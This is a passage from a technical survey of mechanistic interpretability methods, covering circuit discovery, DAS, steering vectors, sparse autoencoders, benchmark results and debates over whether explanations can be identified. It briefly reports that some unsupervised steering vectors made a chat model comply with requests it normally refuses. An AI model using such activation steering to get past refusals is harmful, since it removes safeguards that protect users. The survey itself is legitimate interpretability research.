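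Because earlier removals stay in place, ACDC can find parts that separate tests miss. In an OR arrangement of two parts, it removes the first without any loss and then keeps the second. But the resulting circuit includes only one of the two parts, and the search order determines which. Small losses can also add up. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005 would all pass a threshold of 0.01, but together they would raise it by 5.

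Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, built a set of attention heads by adding heads instead of removing them. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured how the preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. To find the heads responsible, they ranked all 384 by an estimate that takes little compute, kept 192, and narrowed these to 48 by intervening on single heads. They then added one head at a time, choosing whichever most improved the set's score. The score combines how much ablating the set reduces the effect with how closely patching the set reproduces it.

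Building a set of 12 heads this way means testing 510 candidate sets, whereas an exhaustive search would test about 70 billion sets of 12 from the 48 heads. Ablating the selected sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols. The heads also affected accuracy outside these artificial prompts, in a task where the model had to decide which of two claims more reports supported. Ablating eight heads chosen on symbols alone lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

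Li and colleagues prove that a greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value under certain conditions, including that adding a head never lowers the score. γ is 1 if heads never gain more together than separately, and smaller otherwise. Even at γ = 1, the guarantee is only 63% of the best value. The proof also covers a simpler score than the one they use, and in their data adding a head sometimes lowered the score. The first two filters evaluate heads individually, so a head that matters only in combination with others may never reach the joint test.

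### Learning which sets matter

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, tests sets from the start and uses gradients to decide which sets to test next:

1. Give every head an inclusion score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest. Draw several sets this way, so that promising heads appear often but others still get a chance.
3. Patch each set into a run on the original prompt and measure the joint effect.
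4. Use a backward pass to raise the scores of heads whose inclusion increases the effect.
5. Reduce k and continue. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

A large set can contain a name mover together with its backups, and so reveal their joint effect. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that only appeared in the same sets. The final ranking comes from gradients recorded during training, so one training run provides circuits of every size.

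The method can also hold some later heads at their normal values so that they can't compensate. In the experiment described earlier, this raised the name movers' effect from 0.14 to 1.16, above that of their backups. Even so, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold no heads fixed by default in any of the three models they tested. Holding all eligible heads fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it made circuits more specific to their task but worse in other respects. One likely reason is that patching heads in sets already exposes many of the same interactions.

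The main experiments covered five tasks in each model and used three scores. Removal is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every head. Preservation is the share of performance left after patching everything outside the circuit. Specificity is removal minus the average damage to other tasks. The averages below give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Removal | Preservation | Specificity |
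|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is hardly better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned scores are optimistic because they are the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task, chosen by those same scores. Training JuntaLearner on large sets of heads first, rather than on single heads throughout, improved all three scores in all three models, which is better evidence for testing heads in sets.

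The clearer advantage is speed in large models. The amount of computation is set by the number of training steps times the number of sets and prompt pairs per step, and it doesn't depend on the number of heads. On Llama's 1,024 heads, the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. But in the two smaller models, training took two to eight times longer than exact patching.

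The main experiments cover only attention heads. The search can still miss rare combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each of the first random sets of 20 has about a 1 in 54 chance of including a particular pair and about a 1 in 430 chance of including a particular trio.

Matryoshka Attribution works in the opposite direction. It patches everything outside a set and learns which components preserve the behaviour. During training, each component's output is a mixture:

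α × (normal output) + (1 − α) × (output on the changed prompt)

At each step, the algorithm draws a random budget k and converts the learned scores into values of α between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A larger budget raises every α, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent would, on average, produce a version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct errors in that estimate. Fractional values of α may create activations that the network never produces, although the final tests patch each component either fully or not at all.

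### Learning a subspace for a known variable

All of these methods choose among components that the researcher has listed in advance. If a variable lies along a direction that involves many neurons, the researcher has to search among directions instead. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed from their interchange interventions, learns the directions that carry a given variable.

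DAS rotates the activation vector, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates it back. This amounts to

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

where h_base and h_source are the activations on the two inputs, and R contains the first k rows of the rotation matrix. These rows all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With the network's weights fixed, training adjusts R to minimise

the average of −log p(y* | h_new) over pairs of base and source inputs

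Here y* is the output of the researcher's algorithm after the matching swap, and p is the probability that the patched network assigns to it.

The network that adds three numbers shows why the rotation matters. Suppose that two neurons mix the stored sum S and the last number w, so that the first neuron is 0.6S − 0.8w and the second is 0.8S + 0.6w. The base input is again (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 1), so replacing only S with its source value should give 12.

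| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Source | 4.6 | 7.8 | 10 |
| Base with neuron 1 patched | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.96 |
| Base with neuron 2 patched | −0.6 | 7.8 | 11.04 |
| Base with direction (0.6, 0.8) patched | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12 |

Neither neuron passes the test, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) does. Training would find it by gradually turning R until the outputs match.

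For each pair of inputs, a training step needs a forward pass on the source, then a forward and a backward pass on the patched base. The researcher has to repeat the training for every layer and position that might hold the variable. DAS also needs an algorithm with a named variable, so it can't find variables nobody has thought of. Even when a swap succeeds, the network may not normally use the subspace.

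### Searching for directions without a hypothesis

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner dropped the need for a named variable. They look for a steering vector v of fixed length that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

maximise ‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = r

The researcher adds the resulting vector while the model generates text, then reads the text to see what has changed. The researcher can find more vectors by repeating the search and requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Some of the vectors Mack and Turner found made a chat model comply with requests it normally refuses.

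Gradients make this search feasible in a space where random testing is hopeless. Adding a short vector v at the early layer changes the later layer by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how each small change at the early layer affects the later one. Suppose J stretches one of 768 perpendicular directions by a factor of 30 and leaves the other lengths unchanged. A random vector has only about 4% of its length along the stretched direction. Multiplying it by J and then by the transpose of J makes that part 900 times larger relative to the rest, and takes about as much compute as a forward and a backward pass. After two such rounds, the vector points almost exactly along the stretched direction.

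For longer vectors the network is no longer close to linear, and the search may stop at a direction that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Choosing r also requires a trade-off between changing the text and keeping it coherent. The search favours directions with large overall effects on later activations, so it can miss one that makes a small change with important consequences.

In *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), Mack and Turner later learned many such directions together. Different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so the number of vectors found isn't a count of behaviours. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), Goldman-Wetzler and Turner report more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each make a model write code.

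### Replacing directions with a list of features

A feature dictionary replaces the infinite choice of directions with a finite list, which researchers can reuse for many behaviours. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation x from a few active features:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x ≈ Dz + c

Each entry of z measures how active a feature is, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training keeps both the reconstruction error and the number of active features low. According to Bhalla and colleagues, dictionaries have about 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones.

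Only a few features are active at once. Kramár and colleagues mention successful dictionaries with 10 to 20 active features at each token position in a layer of 500 neurons. Fifteen active features have 32,768 subsets, so at 1,000 runs a second a researcher could ablate every combination at one position in about half a minute. Activating inactive features requires a much larger search. At the same rate, testing all pairs from a dictionary of 65,000 features would take over three weeks.

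The dictionary is the main source of error. The search leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which is the difference between x and Dz + c. Arora and colleagues treat this remainder as a component with its own score, which at least shows how much of the behaviour depends on it. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that vary with the random seed used in training.

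Feature labels can also be wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that the logit lens, which uses the model's output direction for each token as a feature, was better than sparse autoencoders at making a model mention simple topics. They suspect that mislabelled features were a major reason. The logit lens needs no training, but it only has features for single tokens.

Even very large dictionaries have had substantial gaps. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, and performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much computing power.

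### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks and models. One track tests how well a method locates a variable, and the other tests how well it finds circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both tracks.

The first table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama-3.1-8B that produced the predicted output, at the best layer for each method. The first three variables are attributes of cities, and the fourth is the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

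| Variable | Swap the whole vector | Choose coordinates | Choose dictionary features | DAS | DAS with a nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62 | 80 | 72 | 83 | 89 |
| Country | 53 | 59 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| Language | 57 | 64 | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Carried 1 | 45 | 58 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

If the dictionary had separate features for these variables, choosing the right ones should work about as well as DAS. Choosing features scored 7 to 13 points lower than DAS, and also lower than choosing ordinary coordinates. This suggests that the features don't correspond well to these variables, although the procedure for choosing them may also have lowered the scores.

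The nonlinear step improved the results for cities by 6 to 15 points. Arad and colleagues warn that highly flexible methods of this kind can find variables that the model doesn't contain, much as a powerful probe can memorise its answers.

The circuit track ranks components or connections and tests circuits of increasing size, patching everything outside them. At each size, faithfulness is 1 if the circuit scores the right answer above the alternative by as much as the full network does, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. MIB reports the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (CPR, higher is better) and the area between that curve and 1 (CMD, lower is better). The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, using gradient scores for connections.

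| Task | CMD, random order | CMD, attribution patching | CMD, integrated gradients | CPR, attribution patching | CPR, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
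| Science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Integrated gradients has the higher CPR on every task, but on CMD it is no better overall than plain attribution patching. The two scores must also come from different circuits, because a curve with an area of 2.08 beneath it has an area of at least 1.08 between it and 1, not 0.01. Choosing only components that push the output towards the right answer raises CPR, but a circuit that behaves like the full network also needs the components that push the output away from that answer.

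In the 2025 shared task, averaging the scores of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, better than the 2.30 from exact patching of every connection. One team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between resamples of the data, and obtained some of the best CMD scores. But on the questions about colours in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching.

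By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, ahead of 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full network at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the preference for the right answer several times over. Arora and colleagues note that CPR rewards this exaggeration. They also say it gives too much weight to large circuits, because a random ordering of components scores about 0.25 just from circuits containing more than half of them. On their own measure, which counts correct preferences and emphasises small circuits, their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component.

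Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka's published circuits on the benchmark's public test data. Across 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner's CMD averaged 0.24 and Matryoshka's 0.92. JuntaLearner's circuits also did better on removal and specificity, while Matryoshka's preserved more of the behaviour at small sizes. One would expect this, since JuntaLearner learns by patching the circuit and Matryoshka by patching everything else. The JuntaLearner figures come from a single run per combination, without task-specific tuning.

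### Choosing a method

The best method depends on whether the researcher wants to rank known components, find a set that works together, or discover new directions. Compute requirements are for one pair of prompts unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Aim | Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank a few hundred heads | Exact patching | One forward pass per head, or two with both noising and denoising | Effects that appear only in combination |
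| Screen a very large number of neurons | Attribution patching, then exact patches of the top candidates | Two forward passes and one backward pass, plus one forward pass per candidate | Saturated and cancelling effects |
| Get better gradient estimates | AtP\* or integrated gradients | AtP\*: about one extra backward pass per layer. Integrated gradients: one forward and one backward pass per point | How components combine |
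| Extract a small circuit of connections | ACDC | One forward pass per connection | Interchangeable parts, except the last one tested |
| Find heads whose joint removal stops a behaviour in a large model | JuntaLearner | One training run, with a cost that doesn't depend on the number of heads | Rare combinations of three or more heads |
| Find components that preserve a behaviour | Matryoshka Attribution | One training run for all circuit sizes | Backups elsewhere in the network, and damage to other tasks |
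| Locate a named variable | DAS | One training run per layer and position | Variables outside the hypothesis |
| Look for unexpected behaviours | Unsupervised steering vectors | One training run per vector | Directions with small but important effects |
| Study many behaviours with the same units | Sparse autoencoder, combined with a method above | One long training run per layer, plus the search | Whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild |

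## When several explanations pass the same tests

Each of these methods returns a circuit, a ranking or a subspace, but none shows whether a different answer would pass the same tests. A large network has too many alternatives to check, but researchers can compare the subcircuits of a toy network one by one.

One comparison ended with two leading candidates, subcircuits 34 and 44. Both behaved like the full network, even on noisy inputs and on inputs outside the normal range. To distinguish between them, the researchers changed unit values in four ways and checked whether each subcircuit still predicted the full network's behavior.

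| Unit changed | Values inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | Within the normal range | 34 tracks the full network slightly better than 44 |
| Inside the subcircuit | Far outside it | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Within the normal range | 34 and 44 both pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Far outside it | Every subcircuit fails |

Only the first kind of intervention separated the two subcircuits, and the gap was small. Extreme values inside the subcircuit probably failed to separate them because each unit applies the tanh function, which levels off near 1 for large positive inputs and near −1 for large negative ones. Suppose the last unit computes tanh(0.5a) in one subcircuit and tanh(0.8a) in the other. For a = 0.5, the outputs are 0.24 and 0.38, but for a = 10, both are above 0.999. So a harsher intervention is not always a stricter test. The last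 row is evidence against both subcircuits, because units they leave out can affect the behaviour, but it doesn't help us choose between them.

### Estimating a score and identifying a mechanism

Asiaee's certificates estimate an explanation's score but don't rule out other explanations with the same score. If two explanations make different predictions for one in every thousand interventions, their fidelities can differ by at most 0.001, which is far too little to detect with a margin of 0.05.

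If several explanations predict the same result for every intervention in the distribution, more runs won't distinguish between them. This is the case for the place in the addition network that might store either a + b or a and b separately.

A question is identifiable if the available kind of evidence leaves only one possible answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the statistical version, which requires different parameters to produce different distributions of data. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use data to distinguish between them. A researcher can therefore estimate an effect very precisely without identifying the mechanism behind it.

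### How many explanations fit one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the same tests. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in both ways researchers use on larger networks.

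In the first search, Méloux and colleagues began by running every possible subnetwork on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for consistent ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each circuit. An assignment counted as consistent if running the neurons and then translating their activations into 0s and 1s gave the same result as translating first and then applying the gates. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent assignments each, or 45,543 in total.

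One neuron can have several readings. A neuron that adds two binary inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It computes OR if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and AND if we set it between 1 and 2. Either reading is acceptable as long as the gates we assign to later neurons are consistent with it.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for places in the network that could hold their intermediate variables, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 mappings that met this requirement, not counting narrower versions of the same mapping, with at least one for each algorithm.

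As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its final part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network had either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

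These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect. The search counts two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection, and all 85 can be sufficient at the same time. They conflict only if each is claimed to be the circuit the intact network uses, and a test that removes the rest of the network can't settle that. The second search is harder to dismiss because it kept the network intact and two different algorithms still got perfect scores. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

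Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations pass the same tests. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. The researchers also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison fits only if the explanations of a network make the same predictions for every intervention. If they match only on the interventions someone has tried, another experiment might distinguish them.

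### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

A patch can even produce the predicted behaviour by a route that is inactive in normal runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. It takes two ingredients:

- A disconnected direction, along which activations differ between prompts but which later layers ignore.
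- A dormant direction, to which later layers would respond but along which activations hardly vary.

Activations vary along a direction halfway between these two because it includes the first, and changes along it affect the output because it includes the second. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, and the behaviour score is x + 2h₂, where x reaches the output by a route outside the layer. The base prompt has x = 1 and the source prompt has x = −1. As in distributed alignment search (DAS), patching along a direction replaces only the activation's component in that direction. The source activation minus the base activation is (−2, 0), which has a component of −1.41 along v = (0.71, 0.71), so the patch adds −1.41v, or (−1, −1), to the base activation.

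| Patch | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The last patch gives exactly the source prompt's score, even though replacing the whole layer has no effect. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains. Here only neuron 2 remains, and patching along it has no effect.

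Each neuron block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names in the neuron block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

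| What they patched | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the network really uses the direction in the residual stream, while the patch in the neuron block activates a normally dormant route. They expect most neuron blocks between two communicating components to contain directions that have this effect when patched.

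### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Patching the direction in the neuron block changed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They read this as a failure to find anything in the block. The share of the lead removed can also be misleading. If only two names are possible and the probability of the right one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it loses half its lead but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so if patching each of three components removes half the lead, patching all three would reverse the answer.

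Wu and colleagues also argue that the detection test rejects good explanations. They use a three-neuron network from the original paper, where the activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the input to the output, so patching its activation from x = 5 into the run on x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of that neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this direction raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

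This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the supposed illusion larger, but here it removes the illusion. However, the suspect direction between the first two neurons has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also keeps its full effect, and the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this toy network.

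They also argue more generally that several descriptions can fit the same computation. In the two-neuron example, we can replace h₁ and h₂ with p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The score becomes x + √2(p − q). On natural inputs, p and q are equal, so they cancel. The patch changes only p. We can say that it activates a dormant direction, or that it disturbs one of two signals that normally cancel. We can't distinguish these descriptions by intervening on this layer, because they are the same equation in different coordinates. Makelov and colleagues accept the equivalence, but they find it implausible that nearly every such neuron block in a real network would contain cancelling signals.

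The two teams largely agree on the measurements. In their own run, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 4% in the neuron block and 70% in the residual stream. The teams disagree about what a researcher can conclude from a successful patch. Patching the direction in the neuron block shifts the answer, but that doesn't establish that the block passes on the order of the names, because replacing the whole block doesn't reduce the right name's lead.

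### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS looks for variables only along straight directions. Some variables may have a more complicated encoding, so it would seem sensible to allow more flexible maps from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what goes wrong if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network under every swap built from real inputs, given five assumptions:

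- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A network that has memorised all 1,000 sums of three digits shows roughly how this works. Its activations still reveal which digits it received, so a flexible map can use them to compute S = a + b, the sum of the first two digits. If a researcher changes S from 3 to 9 while the third digit stays at 3, the map only has to translate this back into an activation that makes the network answer 12, such as the one for the input (4, 5, 3). The swap then succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, added a and b.

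In practice the map has to be learned, and Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can be. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network of adjustable size. In one task, a small network is given two pairs of vectors and has to output "true" if the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are no longer available there. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even for an untrained network.

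They then tested an algorithm for indirect object identification in the Pythia language models, with one variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the flexible map reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, whereas rotations came close only after the model had learned the task.

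There are several possible replies:

- Test on new material. The proof says that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low.
- Restrict the map to rotations. This avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and there is evidence of exceptions. Sutter and colleagues find the results for rotations intuitively encouraging but can't justify that intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.
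- Report how the score changes with the map's complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and never agreed on the right balance.

An untrained network is a useful control. If the same kind of map scores as well on it as on the trained network, the score is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Stating which explanations are left

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim should come with three things: the quantity the researcher wants to know (the estimand), the interventions that count as evidence about it (the intervention class), and the set of explanations that this evidence can't distinguish (the equivalence class). For the direction in the neuron block of layer 8, these might look like this.

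- Estimand: the average share of the right name's lead that disappears when the order of the names changes along this direction.
- Intervention class: patches along the direction, and patches of the whole block, between prompts that differ only in the order of the names.
- Explanations left: the patch activates a dormant direction, or equivalently disturbs one of two signals that normally cancel. The patch of the whole block counts against the idea that the block normally passes on the order.

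Joshi and colleagues also rank claims by the evidence they need. Claims about correlation need only observations, claims about the average effect of a change need interventions, and counterfactual claims, about what would have happened in a particular case, need the most. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take about half as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance when a paper presented a patching result as a claim about "the" circuit. The share depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes".

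They describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for some questions about networks. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a head ablated and see whether the answer changes. The rerun doesn't settle what else to hold fixed, however, and the backup heads show that this choice can reverse the result.

Another objection is that researchers should judge explanations by how useful they are on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that an explanation's success on one task carries over to another only if that success rules out explanations that would do well on the first task and fail on the second.

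### Choosing an intervention that separates them

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. Similarly, a researcher can often find a test that distinguishes between explanations of a network by working out in advance where they predict different results.

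Suppose three explanations remain for a place P in a network that computes XOR from inputs a and b.

- Explanation 1: P holds "a or b", and the network answers 1 unless P is 0 or both inputs are 1.
- Explanation 2: P holds "a but not b", and the network answers 1 if either P or "b but not a" is 1.
- Explanation 3: the network ignores P.

All three give the right answer on every ordinary input. The table shows what they predict when a researcher copies P from a source run into a base run.

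| Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap does not help distinguish the three explanations, however often the researcher repeats it. The other two swaps are enough to distinguish all three. The first two explanations disagree on 6 of the 16 possible swaps.

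The same procedure works on a larger scale:

1. Write each explanation as a program that predicts the result of any intervention in the class. Include the possibility that the component does nothing.
2. Run these programs on many candidate interventions and keep the ones where the predictions differ. This doesn't require running the network.
3. Prefer interventions that keep activations within their normal range and for which the predicted difference is larger than the usual variation between prompts.
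4. Run the network on prompts that played no part in finding the explanations, and discard those that predict wrongly.

Sometimes the explanations predict the same results for every change to a single part, so the researcher has to change several parts together to distinguish them. Hu and colleagues describe an example from neuroscience. During the delay before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, or the halves might support each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. This result fits both explanations, because the silenced half might have recovered by itself or with help from the other. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the end of the delay, which suggests that the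 intact half had restored the silenced one in the first experiment.

If no available intervention can distinguish two explanations, whether this matters depends on what the explanations are for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for steering, it may be enough to know which subspace holds a group of related concepts, even if the direction of each concept remains uncertain. To edit a single piece of knowledge, a researcher would need to tell those directions apart.

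## Revising the explanation and automating the loop

A single intervention rarely shows which explanation is right, because most outcomes are possible under several explanations and only more likely under some than others. A researcher has to decide how much the last result should raise or lower confidence in an explanation before revising it or choosing the next intervention.

### How far a result should move belief

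Bayes' rule answers this in terms of odds, the probability that an explanation is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the explanation is right) / P(result if a rival is right)

Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a probability of 0.2, so its odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The explanation predicts some outcome with probability 0.9, and its rivals together give that outcome a probability of 0.3. If the outcome occurs, the odds triple, because 0.9/0.3 = 3. If it doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.7, which reduces them to a seventh of their original value.

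| Results so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One success | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Two independent successes | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Four independent successes | 20.25 | 0.95 |
| One failure | 0.036 | 0.03 |
| Two successes and a failure | 0.32 | 0.24 |

One failure almost cancels two successes. A failure would be weaker evidence if the experiment were unreliable, for instance because the code often patched the wrong position. If a correct explanation failed the test 30% of the time, one failure would lower the probability that the explanation is correct from 0.20 to only 0.10.

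How strongly a success supports an explanation depends mainly on how likely that success would be under the rival explanations. In the network that adds three digits, a place that plays no role passes 6.7% of random swaps. If the only rival explanation is that the place plays no role, one successful swap raises the explanation's probability from 0.20 to 0.77. If the network outputs only whether the total is odd or even, an unused place passes half of the swaps, and one success raises the probability only to 0.31.

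The table also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the rivals' 0.3 arises because some of them predict the outcome and the rest rule it out. After one success, only the rivals that predicted it remain, and they will probably predict the same outcome when the researcher repeats the patch with "Anna" in place of "Mary". If a second success has probability 0.95 under these rivals and 0.99 under the explanation, it multiplies the odds by 1.04 and raises the explanation's probability from 0.43 to 0.44. Ten such near-copies would raise it only to 0.53, whereas counting all eleven successes as independent would give a probability above 0.9999.

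### Fresh interventions after a revision

When an explanation fails a test, the researcher revises it until it accounts for the result. The old results are then weak evidence for the new version, because the researcher would have rejected any revision that didn't fit them.

Suppose a researcher has run ten interventions, each with two equally likely outcomes. A random explanation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. Someone who tries 700 random variants has about an even chance of finding one that does. On ten new interventions, that variant again has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all. Few people would try 700 variants by hand, but a program can, and an explanation with adjustable numbers covers many variants at once.

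The equation for the S-inhibition heads, 2.31P + 0.99T, has two such numbers. A least-squares fit to the six average scores gives exactly these values, so the equation's 7% error measures how well it fits those averages. A researcher could test how well it predicts by keeping both numbers fixed and applying the equation to new templates. However, Wang and colleagues' test with longer openings could have counted against another part of their revised explanation, because the score could have dropped sharply if the signal had encoded absolute position.

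As a simple precaution, researchers can set some interventions aside before the first test and use them only on the finished explanation. The 738 runs calculated earlier are enough to test one finished explanation. Testing five on the same reserved runs takes 1,060 runs to keep the same margin and confidence for all five together. If researchers revise an explanation in response to the results, they need a new reserved set to test the revision. They need one even if they use confidence sequences, which allow repeated looks at the results for a fixed explanation but not for one that changes after each look.

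*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) applies a stricter version of this rule. The computer runs the held-out interventions only after the predictions are final, so nobody can tune anything to the results, even by accident.

### Agents that propose and test a role

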